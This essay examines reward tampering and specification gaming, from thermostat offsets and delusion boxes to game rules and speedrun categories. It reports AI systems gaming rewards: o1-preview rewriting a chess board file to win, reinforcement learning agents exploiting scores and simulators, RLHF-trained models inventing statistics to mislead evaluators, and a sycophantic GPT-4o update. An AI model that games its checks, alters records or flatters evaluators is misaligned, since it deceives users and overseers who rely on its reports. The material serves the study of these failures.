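The harder part is choosing the range. Draughts and sunshine on the wall will shift the reading a little, so the tenant has to tolerate some error, say one degree either way. An agent that knows this can raise the offset by 1 and keep the room at 19 °C all winter while the display shows 20. This saves fuel but leaves the tenant colder, and the error never leaves the intended range. The designer could reply that the range was meant for accidental shifts, not deliberate ones, but then the test would again depend on the agent's motives.

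Everitt and colleagues avoid this question in their example by stipulating that any fake observation falls outside the range. They use a version of the rocks-and-diamonds grid in which the agent sees only the four tiles near it and gets reward for the diamonds it sees in the goal area. Stepping on a special tile adds a fake diamond to its view, like a small picture taped to the camera lens. Adding a fifth fake removes them all. The agent earns the most reward by covering all four tiles with fake diamonds and then going to the goal area.

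### Delusion boxes

The fake diamonds are a limited form of an older idea, the *delusion box*, which Ring and Orseau introduced in 2011. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) sets out their argument. A delusion box is a function d that turns observations into other observations. The environment sends the observation o_e, and the agent receives

o = d(o_e)

The agent may be unsure whether such a box exists, so the argument includes its estimate of that probability. The box would give it a constant reward of 1, the maximum, while it expects an average reward below 1 without the box. Ring and Orseau conclude that a reinforcement learning agent will choose the box. They argue that an agent built to predict its observations will choose it too, because the box's output is easier to predict than the world, but that an agent that seeks knowledge won't choose it consistently.

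Hibbard (2013), in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, calls the delusion box a precise analogy to the rats that pressed a bar to stimulate their own brains. The analogy holds for an agent whose box always produces the maximum reward, but the formula o = d(o_e) covers more than delusion. The agent that raises the offset by 7 uses d(x) = x + 7, and the installer who corrects for a cold wall uses d(x) = x + 2. Glasses also turn one observation into another. Whether the function deludes anyone depends on whether it moves the observation closer to the target or further from it.

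An agent sometimes has its own reason not to use the box. Everitt and colleagues point out that if the agent sees through the same camera as the reward function, it may need accurate observations to act. This reason disappears if the two have separate cameras. For example, an agent that uses a camera to find its way round the flat can ruin the thermostat without losing any information it needs.

Hibbard's remedy is to define what the agent maximizes in terms of its model of the world instead of its observations. The thermostat agent would estimate the room's temperature from all its information, including that the furnace was off and a lamp was shining on the sensor. Switching on the lamp would not help it, because it would attribute the higher reading to the lamp.

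This works only if the agent's model is accurate. Hibbard admits this, but says that an agent with a bad model will have simpler problems than wireheading, like a man who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer. The reward function also has to read the model correctly. Everitt and colleagues describe two models that both give a 90% chance that the world is in state 1 rather than state 2. One stores this belief as (0.9, 0.1) and the other as (0.1, 0.9), so a reward function written for one would encourage the opposite behaviour when attached to the other.

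The agent's model contains the room air, the air at the sensor and the displayed number as separate quantities, so the designer can specify which one to reward. A reward signal alone doesn't allow this. But even if the model is perfect, the designer must still ask the tenant, the biologist or the engineer which quantity to choose.

### Barometers under domes

In *Defining AI wireheading*, Armstrong tried to define wireheading without listing in advance which devices belong to the measurement. He imagines an AI whose task is to increase air pressure. He thinks it clearly wireheads if it rewrites its reward counter, alters the wire leading to the counter, threatens the people who decide on the signal, takes control of the world's barometers, or builds a small dome around each barometer and pumps in air. If the AI instead fills the atmosphere with carbon dioxide, he thinks it has failed to do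 what people wanted but has not clearly wireheaded.

Under his definition, the agent doesn't move towards a goal G, it instead manipulates a "narrow measurement channel" that people intended to measure G, and the channel then no longer measures G. The domes satisfy all three conditions, because the air around the barometers is a tiny part of the atmosphere and its pressure no longer reflects the rest. The carbon dioxide changes the whole atmosphere, so the channel isn't narrow, and the barometers still show the true pressure.

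On the thermostat, the definition gives the expected answers for all three task-givers. The lamp manipulates a narrow channel if G is a warm flat, and moves towards G if G is a warm specimen. The definition is harder to apply to mixed strategies. Suppose the agent heats the flat to 18 °C and raises the offset by 3, so that the display shows 21. Armstrong's "instead of" doesn't fit this agent, because it has moved 4 of the 7 degrees towards G and also corrupted the channel. Yet the tenant would surely complain about the last 3 degrees, and under the test that Everitt and colleagues propose, they are an error of +3.

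Armstrong accepts that the word "narrow" also leaves a grey area. A dome around the whole planet wouldn't count as wireheading, and the small domes could grow and merge until they became that dome, so there must be unclear cases in between. One person replying to the post disputes this, arguing that a small change in what an agent wants can produce a sudden change in what it does, and that no reasonably simple goal would lead an agent to build medium-sized domes.

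The reply is plausible for an AI that can build wherever it likes, but circumstances can also determine the size of a dome. If a law kept the AI a kilometre away from every barometer, the smallest dome it could build around one would be two kilometres wide. If people kept installing barometers, the domes would eventually cover inhabited areas, with no change in the AI's goal. Similarly, in a building with a sensor in every room, a thermostat agent that warms the air around each sensor comes close to heating the building. Extra sensors can make honest work the easiest option, without anyone having to define where "narrow" ends.

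Another reply describes how a trained agent's behaviour depends on which link it has adopted as its goal. An agent that wanted high pressure near all barometers would build the domes, or destroy all but one barometer and drop the last into the core of Jupiter. An agent that wanted high readings would break the instruments. If training had taught it to protect the earth from radiation, which thicker air also does, it might put an iron shell around the planet, whether or not it had any radiation sensors.

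A more sceptical reader asked why anyone should separate wireheading from other ways of exploiting a reward, since the remedy is always a reward that matches the real goal. Someone answered that different failures may need different remedies, and the example of the flat supports this. A second sensor across the room would counter the lamp, and a lock on the settings menu would protect the offset. Neither would stop an agent from warming the flat by burning the tenant's furniture. The reading would then be accurate, so the designer would have to add the furniture to the goal.

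## Maximizing a game score: which means the rules allow

Even when a task-giver says exactly which number they want, an agent can reach it in ways they never had in mind. Suppose a company enters its program in a contest between game-playing AIs and wants only the highest score on the screen. Armstrong uses almost this case in *Defining AI wireheading*, where he writes that if we "really don't care how" the AI gets its score, there is no wireheading, just an AI that follows a correct objective.

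As in the soup contest, when the score is itself the target, the two can't differ. But Armstrong's remark applies only to people who don't care how the score is reached, and most people who ask for a high score do care. Someone who challenges a friend to beat their pinball record doesn't expect the friend to open the machine and turn the counter by hand, though they probably wouldn't think to forbid it.

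The *permitted means* of a task are the ways the task allows someone to change the signal. The philosopher Bernard Suits built his definition of a game around this idea.

### Reaching the end state without winning

*What Is a Game?* (Suits, 1967) starts with poker, which a player wins by having more money at the end than at the start. If another player repays him a hundred-dollar debt during the game, or he hits someone on the head and takes their money, he has more money but hasn't won at poker, because the rules limit how he may get it.

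Suits therefore separates the end state from the win. In his 1978 book *The Grasshopper*, he calls the end state, such as a ball in a hole or a runner across a line, the "prelusory goal", and says one can describe it "before, or independently of, any game" (quoted in The Marginalian's *The Grasshopper, the Game of Life, and the “Lusory Attitude”*, 2026). Winning means bringing about that state by permitted means only.

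Chess is the hardest case for this account. If breaking a rule means failing to win, an illegal move can't be a means of winning, and it is hard to see what the rules restrict. Suits answers that they restrict how a player may reach the final position. A player can slide a knight along a diagonal to a square where it helps to trap the enemy king. The move is possible but illegal, so the player reaches the position without winning.

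On this view, someone who cheats at a game can't win it. A golfer who lies about his score may take home the trophy, but his aim has changed from winning the game to owning a trophy.

Later writers on games mostly quote a shorter version of Suits's definition: playing a game is the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles. Mitchell complains in *Reconsidering The Grasshopper* that citations of Suits seldom go beyond it. The longer version is more useful here because it treats the end state and the means as separate parts of what someone asks for.

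A task-giver who doesn't care how the score rises has specified a result and allowed any way of reaching it. Suits thinks a game disappears when its rules reach this point of "utter laxity", as golf would if players could use a ball that steered itself into the hole. He calls what remains technical activity, the search for the most efficient way to reach a goal. So Armstrong is right that an AI with this task does nothing wrong by rewriting the score, but its task is different from that of an AI asked to play the game well.

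Armstrong's example also includes a rival AI, which makes it harder to permit everything. Suits's *The Rules of the Game*, an excerpt from his book, describes two retired generals, Ivan and Abdul, who break every rule they can get away with. In their last chess match, Ivan rearranges the pieces to put Abdul's king in checkmate and declares victory. Abdul sweeps everything but his king to the floor and points out that the king is free to move. Ivan protests that the game ended at checkmate, appealing to the rules he has just ignored, and the match turns into a fight. Two AIs that can both rewrite the scoreboard would have the same problem, since each could overwrite the other's total. Their contest would need at least a rule for when it is over.

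### Players who accept the exploit

Suits's claim that a cheat can't win may seem too strict, because players often accept tricks that a game's makers never intended. Some extreme examples come from speedrunning, in which people compete to finish a video game as fast as possible.

Everitt and colleagues used a bug in Super Mario to illustrate how an agent might tamper with its reward function. People have used such a bug for years. A player known as SethBling told Fortune (2016) that he had used glitches in Super Mario World to write 331 bytes of code into the console's memory. The code was for Flappy Bird, a simple phone game, which then ran in place of Mario. He entered all of it through moves in the game, such as jumping and spitting out shells, and used only the cartridge, a console and a controller, according to Digital Trends' *Speedrunner transforms Super Mario World into Flappy Bird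 without hacking tools*. Players call this technique *arbitrary code execution*.

The same technique can finish the game. Stevivor's *The Super Mario World Credits Warp speedrun performed without an emulator* describes a run in which SethBling arranged an early level so that the game wrote certain data to its memory and then ran it, taking him straight to the closing credits. Kotaku Australia says that beating the game this way in under a minute doesn't invalidate speedruns that play it as intended, because the two belong to different categories.

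*Hacking Reality to Save the Princess* (2020) recounts how its author watched a player use glitches to force the ending of Super Mario Bros. 3 about three minutes after the title screen. The author wrote a post arguing that such runs should have their own category, then looked up the leaderboard rules and found that they already did. In the "Any%" category, timing stops when Mario appears in the princess's chamber, and a run is invalid if the game crashes. In "Any% (No Wrong Warp)", players may not use the kind of glitch that sends Mario to the wrong place, and timing stops when he enters the door after defeating Bowser, the final enemy. A run that jumps to the ending can set a record in the first category but doesn't count as finished in the second, because Mario never goes through that door.

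Some communities describe such distinctions in great detail. TASVideos publishes speedruns whose makers prepare every button press in advance, usually with an emulator, a program that imitates a console. The table shows how the site's rules for its Standard class, which holds most of its runs, apply to four ways of playing.

| What the player does | Fastest completion | Full completion | Glitchless |
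|---|---|---|---|
| Plays without glitches | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Uses glitches to move faster | Yes | Yes | No |
| Enters new code through the controller and skips to the ending | Yes | No | No |
| Changes the game's memory with an outside cheating device | No | No | No |

The categories can differ in the required end state as well as in the permitted means. On racetime.gg, a site for live races, a glitchless run of Super Mario Land 2 must beat the final enemy, Wario, while an Any% run only has to trigger the staff credits. TASVideos' *Super Mario World* describes a run that had to finish the game without completing any level as intended. The player could corrupt the game's memory freely but could use arbitrary code only to escape from a crash.

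Suits can accept all this. Someone who skips to the credits in Any% breaks none of its rules and so wins, though the same skip would be cheating in the glitchless category. House rules show that nobody can identify a cheat without knowing which game the player agreed to play, but they don't show that a cheat can win. The cartridge's program doesn't help identify cheats, because it lets players run their own code just as it lets them make Mario jump.

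None of these communities permits everything. The Credits Warp category for Yoshi's Island, another game in the series, uses arbitrary code, and yoshi.science lists no restrictions for it "other than the universal bans". In its *Leaderboard Rules*, ZeldaSpeedRuns encourages players to use glitches in almost all cases, but bans tilting the cartridge in the console and modifying a controller to give it new functions. Even people who seem not to care how players reach the end expect them to get there through the game itself.

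### The boat that circled for points

Armstrong also discusses CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that has been a standard example of gaming a reward since 2016. Dario Amodei and colleagues trained an agent on it with the game's score as the reward. Players understand that the aim is to finish ahead of the other boats, but the score comes from hitting targets along the course. *AI Finds A Way* recounts that the agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a circle and knock over three targets just as they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but scored on average 20 percent more than human players.

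Armstrong thinks the CoastRunners agent was probably not wireheading, which by his definition requires a narrow measurement channel. The game is a small world where the agent is supposed to go round and hit targets, so he thinks the agent only found an unusual way to do that. He would be more inclined to call it wireheading if an agent went round in circles for points in SimCity, where the score is meant to reflect building and running a whole city.

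This explains why the boat seems a milder case than a rewritten counter, but we can't tell from the size of the game whether the boat did its job. Circling would have been excellent play if its owners had wanted points, but they wanted a race. The Marginalian lists the three types of player who spoil games in Suits's account: cheats, who recognize the goal but not the rules; triflers, who recognize the rules but not the goal; and spoilsports, who recognize neither. The boat behaved like a trifler, because all its moves were legal but it never tried to win the race.

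Human players have found loops like this too. TASVideos has a Score Attack category for runs that aim for the maximum score and otherwise finish as fast as possible, but it doesn't allow infinite scoring loops that delay completion. That rule would disqualify the boat even if the targets kept the same values.

### Told to win at chess

Palisade Research, which studies the offensive capabilities of AI systems, tested what language models do when they are not told which methods are allowed. According to TIME, the researchers told seven models to win against Stockfish, a chess program stronger than any human and far stronger than the models. *Sign Of Real Intelligence?*, a Chess.com report, adds that the models always played Black. Each model had a scratchpad, a text box where it could reason before its next move. It entered its moves through a command line, which also let it run other commands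 on the computer. The team ran hundreds of trials with each model between January 10 and February 13, 2025.

| Model | Tried to get round the game without a hint | Succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| o1-preview (OpenAI) | 37% of trials | 6% of trials |
| DeepSeek R1 | 11% of trials | None |
| o1, o3-mini, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, QwQ-32B-Preview | None | None |

GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet tried to hack the chess game when the researchers prompted them to. Fortune (2025) reports in general terms that the models either had Stockfish choose their moves or changed the game's files.

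The rates are rough. Jeffrey Ladish, one of the researchers, told TIME that companies change their models without notice, so repeating the tests might give different results. The team left out early trials in which o1-preview tried more often, because its rate later dropped, possibly after OpenAI tightened its safeguards. They also think they underestimated R1's success rate, because heavy demand for the model kept them from giving it as much time to think.

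In one game it was losing, o1-preview wrote in its scratchpad that the task was to win against a powerful engine, "not necessarily to win fairly in a chess game". It then changed the stored positions of the pieces, and its opponent resigned.

Carl Bergstrom, a biologist at the University of Washington, objected to calling this cheating. López, in *A Pair of AI Models Purportedly Acquired Consciousness and Cheated at Chess*, quotes his view that it is "anthropomorphizing wildly" to give a model a task and accuse it of cheating when it uses "the moves available to it", which included rewriting the board. López suggests that nobody had properly told the models to keep to legal moves, and thinks that ignoring such an instruction would have been an alignment problem.

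The phrase "moves available" is misleading because, as Suits's diagonal knight shows, a move can be available without being permitted. Someone who asks for a win at chess is asking for a win by legal moves. Chess has fixed rules, which must have appeared many times in the training text of every model in the study. The scratchpad note also suggests that o1-preview could have understood "win" in its ordinary sense, since it mentioned fairness to set it aside.

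Bergstrom still has a point, because the distinction matters only if the researchers had asked for a game of chess. They gave the models a command line and an opponent too strong for them to beat, and a person in that position might well conclude that the puzzle was about the computer. Asking what the task-giver wanted doesn't settle the matter either, because Palisade wanted to see what the models would do and didn't need to beat Stockfish. The study is good evidence that some models read "win" more broadly when they couldn't win by playing, but much weaker evidence that they would break a rule someone had given them.

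Later work tested the effect of explicit prohibitions, though not in chess. In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) regard the chess study as a demonstration in a single toy setting, and they built eight more. In one, a model records sales on the last day of the quarter and can reach its quota only by logging invalid ones, such as a colleague's sale. They count an action as gaming if it scores highly and the model's developers or users didn't intend it. Every model they tested gamed at least sometimes in most of the settings. Grok 4 did so most often, and the two Claude models, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4, least often.

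Telling a model not to exploit particular features of its environment made gaming substantially less common but didn't eliminate it. This settles part of the dispute over the chess study. Much of what people call cheating stops when someone states the rule, as we would expect from Bergstrom's objection. But his objection doesn't excuse the gaming that remains, because those models had been told the rule.

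Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues also compared four pairs of open models. In each pair, developers had made the second model by training the first with reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks, and the second gamed its tasks 32% to 170% more often. This fits the finding that two early reasoning models, o1-preview and R1, were the only ones that tried to game the chess task unprompted. But o1 and o3-mini are also reasoning models and never tried, so this kind of training can't be the whole explanation.

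### Exploiting the score or escaping the game

The CoastRunners agent exploited the score within the game, while o1-preview in the chess study went outside the game to change the board. *AI Finds A Way* makes a similar distinction between agents that exploit a reward and agents that exploit or escape their environment. It includes examples of both from a single project, in which researchers trained teams of agents to fight small battles in the strategy game StarCraft II.

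In one case, the agents earned reward for damaging enemy units, some of which had shields that grew back. Instead of destroying these units, the agents waited for the shields to recover and then damaged them again. *AI Finds A Way* classifies this as exploiting the reward. In the other case, the agents left the area where the simulator let them control their units, and the game's built-in program took over the units and won the battles. The paper classifies this as exploiting the environment.

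But the second case belongs there only because the researchers fixed it by changing the simulator so that the built-in program couldn't step in. If they had penalized the agents for the handover instead, *AI Finds A Way* would have classed the same behaviour as exploiting the reward. A hide-and-seek experiment is just as hard to classify. The hiders learned to pick up a wall and run away with it forever, and the researchers responded by adding both boundaries to the play area and a penalty for leaving it.

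A classification that depends on the repair helps an engineer choose a repair, but to tell whether the agents did what someone had asked, we need to know which means were permitted. A commander who only wants to win the battle could reasonably hand the army to a competent program, but the researchers wanted agents that had learned to fight together, so handing over control defeated their purpose.

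The hide-and-seek agents also learned to climb onto a box and ride it to the hiders' shelter, which worked because the simulator let them push themselves along even when they weren't touching the ground. The researchers had hoped for strategies that a person might try without exploiting flaws in the simulated physics, much like the rule in a glitchless speedrun. Any% speedruns typically allow exploits like this one.

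### Putting the permitted means into the target

A task-giver who cares how the score rises can write this into the target. Let x be the score on the screen, h the full record of how the player got there, and M the set of permitted ways of playing. Then

counted score = x if h is in M, and 0 otherwise

Suppose a program rewrites its memory and the screen shows 1,000,000 points. If M contains every possible record, as it does for Armstrong's task-giver, the counted score is also 1,000,000. If M excludes records in which the program rewrites its memory, the counted score is 0, so the signal and target differ again.

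A gap of this kind shows that the player broke a rule, but not that the player tampered. *Submission #9589* (IgorOliveira666, 2025) offered TASVideos a run of Super Mario World that completes all 96 exits, the ways out of its levels, using arbitrary code. The code only let the player set Mario's speed to the maximum in either direction. The author expected the category to be "a bit" controversial. Under TASVideos's current rules, the run can't join the Standard class, which accepts arbitrary code only in fastest-completion runs. But Mario did complete the exits, so the count of 96 is accurate.

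A separate TASVideos rule bans players from directly manipulating the game's completion statistics. Setting the counter to 96 without visiting the levels would break that rule. It would also come much closer to what Everitt and colleagues call tampering, because the player would be changing the record and not the play. The chess study contains both kinds of conduct. A model that lets an engine choose its moves gets unfair help, but the board still shows the game as it was played, whereas a model that rewrites the board changes the record the program uses to decide who won.

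The formula also requires h, which can't be determined from the score alone. A million points look the same on the screen however the player got them, so speedrunning sites ask for more evidence. TASVideos requires the complete file of button presses, which its judges replay, and ZeldaSpeedRuns advises anyone whose time is close to a record to submit a video. An agent that learns only from its final score gets no such review, so its designer's written rules about permitted means don't affect its reward.

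## Earning a person's approval: when a verdict counts

The rules of a game limit how a player may raise the score, but few people write down rules for winning another person's approval. A person's verdict also depends on what they know, how they feel and who else is in the room, and an agent that deals with people can influence all of these. Much of this influence is ordinary good work, as when a host lights candles before dinner.

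Which kinds of influence are legitimate depends on why the task-giver wants the approval. For a comedian, the audience's approval is the goal, and once people are laughing there is nothing further to check. A contractor who has rewired a house needs a building inspector's approval, but the owner mainly wants wiring that won't start a fire, and the inspector's signature is only evidence of that.

One person gives a chatbot a thumbs-up because its limerick was funny, and another because its answer about a tax deadline looked correct. A program that collects the ratings for training receives the same mark from both.

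### Drugged diners and flattered inspectors

An agent can raise approval by improving the work, by changing what the evaluator knows, or by changing the evaluator. Improving the work is fine whether the task is to please a diner or to pass an inspection. A cook can season the soup better, and a contractor can replace a bad cable.

Changing what the evaluator knows is often fine too. The menu can mention that the cook picked the tomatoes that morning, and the contractor can take the covers off the junction boxes so the inspector sees the joints. Deception is different. A contractor who plasters over a faulty joint has corrupted the inspection. A cook who says a cheap wine comes from a famous estate may make the diner enjoy it more, and a diner who wanted only a pleasant evening has had one. But many diners want to drink a good wine, not just believe they are, and would take back their praise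 if they saw the label.

Changing the evaluator is the hardest case to judge. Suppose the cook puts a drug in the soup that makes everything taste wonderful. The diner's pleasure and praise are both real. A diner who had asked for the drug might be satisfied, but one who came to enjoy the cooking would not. A glass of wine also alters the diner, but it is acceptable because the diner ordered it, so a rule against any alteration would be too strict.

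Giving an inspector a drug that dulls attention is clearly tampering. Coffee also changes the inspector, but it may make a tired one more accurate. If it does, it repairs the measurement, like raising the offset of a thermostat that reads too low.

Flattery shows the difference between the two tasks clearly. A waiter who compliments a diner's choice of wine makes the evening more pleasant. But if the contractor's compliments sway the inspector, the signature is weaker evidence that the wiring is sound, because it depends partly on the inspector's vanity.

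Canned laughter can be legitimate or illegitimate within the same job. If a recording of other people laughing makes viewers at home laugh more, it is part of the show, like the music. But if a television network tests the show on an audience and measures the laughter with a microphone, the microphone will also pick up the recording, and the reading will be too high whatever the network wants to know. Counting only real laughs gives an accurate result if the show will air with the recording, but a misleading one if the network wants to compare the script with others it tested without one.

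Paying a reviewer changes what they report but not what they think. A restaurant critic who takes money for a glowing review may have hated the meal, in which case the cook has failed to please the critic. The payment works only if the cook's goal is the printed review, which is like the mark in the soup contest.

### Under what conditions does approval count?

The drugged diner and the paid critic suggest that people who want approval usually want it under certain conditions. A task's *reference conditions* describe the state an evaluator must be in for the verdict to count, typically informed, uncoerced and unaltered. Like the unbribed judge in the soup contest, these conditions let the signal (the approval given) differ again from the target (the approval wanted).

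Philosophers use a similar idea to explain properties that seem to depend on how people react, such as being funny. They call these properties *response-dependent*, a term that Mark Johnston introduced in 1989. Accounts of this kind have roughly the following form:

x is funny if and only if x tends to amuse suitable people under suitable conditions

Laughter doesn't always show whether something is funny. A good joke is still funny when mourners at a funeral don't laugh at it, and people who have breathed laughing gas may laugh at an ordinary shopping list.

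If "suitable" conditions are whatever conditions make people laugh at funny things, the formula is trivially true and we learn nothing about humour from it. The philosopher Crispin Wright therefore required a substantial description of the conditions, one that doesn't amount to "whatever it takes" for people to get the answer right. Using the conditions people are normally in would avoid the circularity, but normal conditions can be unsuitable. People normally watch television when they are tired, and if everyone took the cook's drug, taking it would become normal too.

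In his essay *Of the Standard of Taste* (1757), David Hume looked for good judges. He retells a story from *Don Quixote* in which two men taste wine from a barrel. One notices a hint of leather and the other a hint of iron, and everyone laughs at them until someone empties the barrel and finds a key on a leather strap. The key proves that the men have sensitive palates, without anyone having to assume that the wine was good or bad. But it doesn't prove that leather spoils a wine, and there is rarely similar evidence to show who is a good judge of jokes.

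Defining tampering is easier than defining funniness, because we need only the conditions under which the task-giver accepts a verdict. The owner of a comedy club may count laughter from people who have had three drinks, while the judge of a comedy competition may not, and neither has to be right about what is funny. But the task-giver can't define these conditions by requiring an evaluator nobody has tampered with, because that would be circular. Requiring an "unaltered" evaluator is also incomplete unless we specify the starting state, since people change over an evening with or without the agent's help.

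When approval is evidence about some target, the task-giver can define suitable conditions for judging without circularity, as those in which verdicts match the target. For example, someone who opens up the walls after a hundred inspections can find out whether inspectors judge more accurately with coffee, with more time, or with the contractor out of the room. This only works if there is another way to check the target, and people often need an inspector because there isn't one.

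### Asking for approval before the agent acts

An agent that plans for high future ratings has a reason to flatter its evaluator. In 2014 Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed *approval-directed agents* as an alternative to agents that pursue goals. In his example, an agent named Arthur estimates how highly its human overseer, Hugh, would rate each possible action if he considered it at length, then takes the action with the highest estimate. Drugging Hugh would raise his later ratings, but that gives Arthur no reason to do it, because Arthur considers only how Hugh would rate the drugging itself.

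For the reference conditions, Christiano preferred something close to ordinary life, such as a few hours at a desk, because he thought very long reflection might change Hugh's priorities in surprising ways. This limits Arthur to actions whose merits Hugh can see. Hugh may also rate an action highly without understanding it, and Christiano accepted that an agent maximizing the ratings might find and take such actions. A later retrospective, *"Act-based approval-directed agents", for IDA skeptics*, describes the hope that such agents wouldn't lie to their supervisors, because the supervisors wouldn't want them to, but adds that this "sounds much simpler than it is".

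Kumar and colleagues also distinguish true feedback from observed feedback when the evaluator is a person. In their example, an automated personal assistant learns from its user's ratings. If it gets the user addicted to games, the user's wishes become easier to predict and satisfy, and the ratings go up. Kumar and colleagues define the true reward by the user's "idealized preferences prior to any manipulation", and the corruption as the difference between these and the preferences the user reports.

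This sets the reference conditions at a time before the assistant did anything wrong, but "manipulation" has the same weakness as "tampering". To apply it, we must already know that hooking someone on a game is manipulation and introducing them to a good novelist isn't.

A single action can also both help a user and interfere with their feedback. Kumar and colleagues describe an assistant that enlarges the text on the user's screen, which mostly affects the user's work but may also make parts of a satisfaction survey harder to notice.

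They have no principled way to tell whether an agent is actively tampering, so they recommend assessing its behaviour in aggregate. The designer measures how much corruption the agent causes and how well it does the task, then compares both with a baseline agent's results. The comparison allows for accidents, such as random moves that knock a block. It can show that a training method encourages tampering, but not whether a particular push was tampering.

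### Decoupled approval

*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) used this kind of comparison to test a training method based on Christiano's idea. An ordinary reinforcement learning agent gets feedback on the action it has just taken. If that action also inflates the feedback, the agent learns to repeat it.

Their method, *decoupled approval*, breaks this link. At each step the agent draws two actions independently from the same policy. It carries out one and asks the supervisor about the other, the *query*. The supervisor rates the query, taking its long-term consequences into account. The agent then uses the rating to make the query more or less likely under its policy, and learns nothing directly about the action it carried out.

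A small invented example shows why this helps. A kitchen agent can cook, which the supervisor rates 1, or press a button, which the supervisor rates 0 but which adds 10 to any rating given at that step. The agent starts by choosing each action half the time.

| Rating | Cooking | Pressing the button |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor's true rating | 1 | 0 |
| Observed, if the agent asks about the action it carries out | 1 | 10 |
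| Observed on average, with an independent query | 6 | 5 |
| The same, if the button raises only ratings of pressing the button | 1 | 5 |

When the agent chooses its query independently of its action, it presses the button half the time, whatever it asks about, so both averages go up by 5. Cooking stays one point ahead, as in the supervisor's true ratings.

Uesato and colleagues prove a general version of this. Let δ(k) be the true rating of query k, c the amount that tampering adds, and g(k) the direction in which the agent's parameters must move to make k more likely. The average update is

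E[(δ(k) + c) g(k)] = E[δ(k) g(k)] + E[c] E[g(k)]

where E means the average. The average splits in this way because c doesn't depend on the query. E[g(k)] is zero, because the probabilities of all the actions must add up to 1 and can't all rise together. The tampering term disappears, and the agent learns on average as if nobody had touched the feedback.

The method was tested in Kumar and colleagues' simulator. The agent had to collect apples in a room that also contained the blocks storing its feedback. An episode counted as tampering if the true and observed feedback ever differed by more than 10. The return was the agent's average score on the real task.

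| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Return |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Learns from approval of the action it takes | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| Trained on a secure reward (baseline) | 6% | 14.8 |

Since the baseline agent had no reason to move the blocks, 6% is roughly the rate of accidents. Most of the improvement came before decoupling was added. Both approval agents tried to maximize only the next rating, so they had no reason to cross the room to reach a block, although the one without decoupling would pick up a block that it happened to pass. The table covers one learning algorithm. With another, decoupling reduced tampering from 26% to 12% of episodes, still twice the baseline rate.

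The supervisor in these experiments was a neural network trained on the true reward. It could not tire, feel flattered or change its mind, so the results don't show that the method would work with a human supervisor.

The proof also assumes that tampering raises the ratings of all queries equally. Uesato and colleagues think this is too strong for many real settings, because some actions, which they call "self-aggrandizing", raise the ratings only of queries about themselves. In the last row of the table, where pressing the button is such an action, it gets a higher average rating than cooking. This happens whenever the agent presses the button more than one time in ten. Uesato and colleagues suggest that the guarantee might still hold with high probability if such actions are rare enough, but they don't prove it.

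Flattery could easily work this way. If an assistant convinces its user that praise is the most useful kind of feedback, the user will rate praise more highly, even when rating it as a hypothetical action.

### Training that made wrong answers more convincing

Decoupled approval also assumes an accurate supervisor. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested what happens when evaluators make mistakes. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) usually starts with people's ratings of a model's outputs. Developers train a second model to predict those ratings, then train the first model to earn high predicted ratings.

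Wen and colleagues gave small language models two tasks in which approval is clearly evidence of correctness. In one, a model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program to solve a problem. They recruited 35 people to judge the answers and gave them three minutes for each. They also recruited 10 students who could program to judge the programs, with ten minutes for each. The researchers already knew which outputs were correct.

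| Task and training reward | Rise in human approval | Wrong outputs accepted before training | Wrong outputs accepted after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, with a reward model trained on judgements of similar answers | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, with a reward model trained on general user preferences | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, with a reward for passing the two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

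Correctness barely rose in any of the three. The trained models invented statistics, picked out passages that supported a wrong answer and argued more consistently for it. Their programs were harder to read and often passed every test an evaluator wrote while failing others. The evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds on average, against 540), so they had not become lazier. When Wen and colleagues trained models on correctness instead, the models improved and misled people far less often, so the imperfect reward was probably responsible.

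The programming result is weaker evidence about ordinary RLHF than the other two, because its reward didn't come from human ratings. The researchers had watched people check programs and found that most ran only a few simple tests, so the researchers used the two simplest tests as a substitute. This reward agreed with human judgements almost as well as those judgements agreed with each other, but a model can learn to pass two tests.

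Whether these models tampered depends on the evaluator. During training, the evaluator was a fixed program, which the models exploited without altering, and Everitt and colleagues call this gaming. People evaluated the models later, and an invented statistic gave them false information about the passage, which is closer to input tampering. The reference conditions were also poor. These people had three minutes, too little time to read a passage of about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) carefully, whereas the people whose judgements fixed the correct answers had no time limit.

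### Users who liked a flattering model

In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, a few days after releasing it. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a model that flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. *Sycophancy* usually means a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear.

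OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, including whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In its early assessment, OpenAI thought that this and other changes had together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because users in a small trial liked it.

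Nobody had bribed or drugged those users, and their approval was genuine. If the target had been to please them in the moment, the update would have succeeded. But OpenAI needed their ratings as evidence of whether the model was a good assistant. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. Long-term satisfaction is still approval, but users give it under better reference conditions, since they have had time to see how the advice turned out.

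### Measuring sycophancy in 2026

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) describes earlier research on sycophancy, in which Perez and colleagues found that larger language models were more likely to repeat a user's preferred answer. Much of the newer work deals with personal advice, where it is harder to tell whether the user wants comfort or a judgement.

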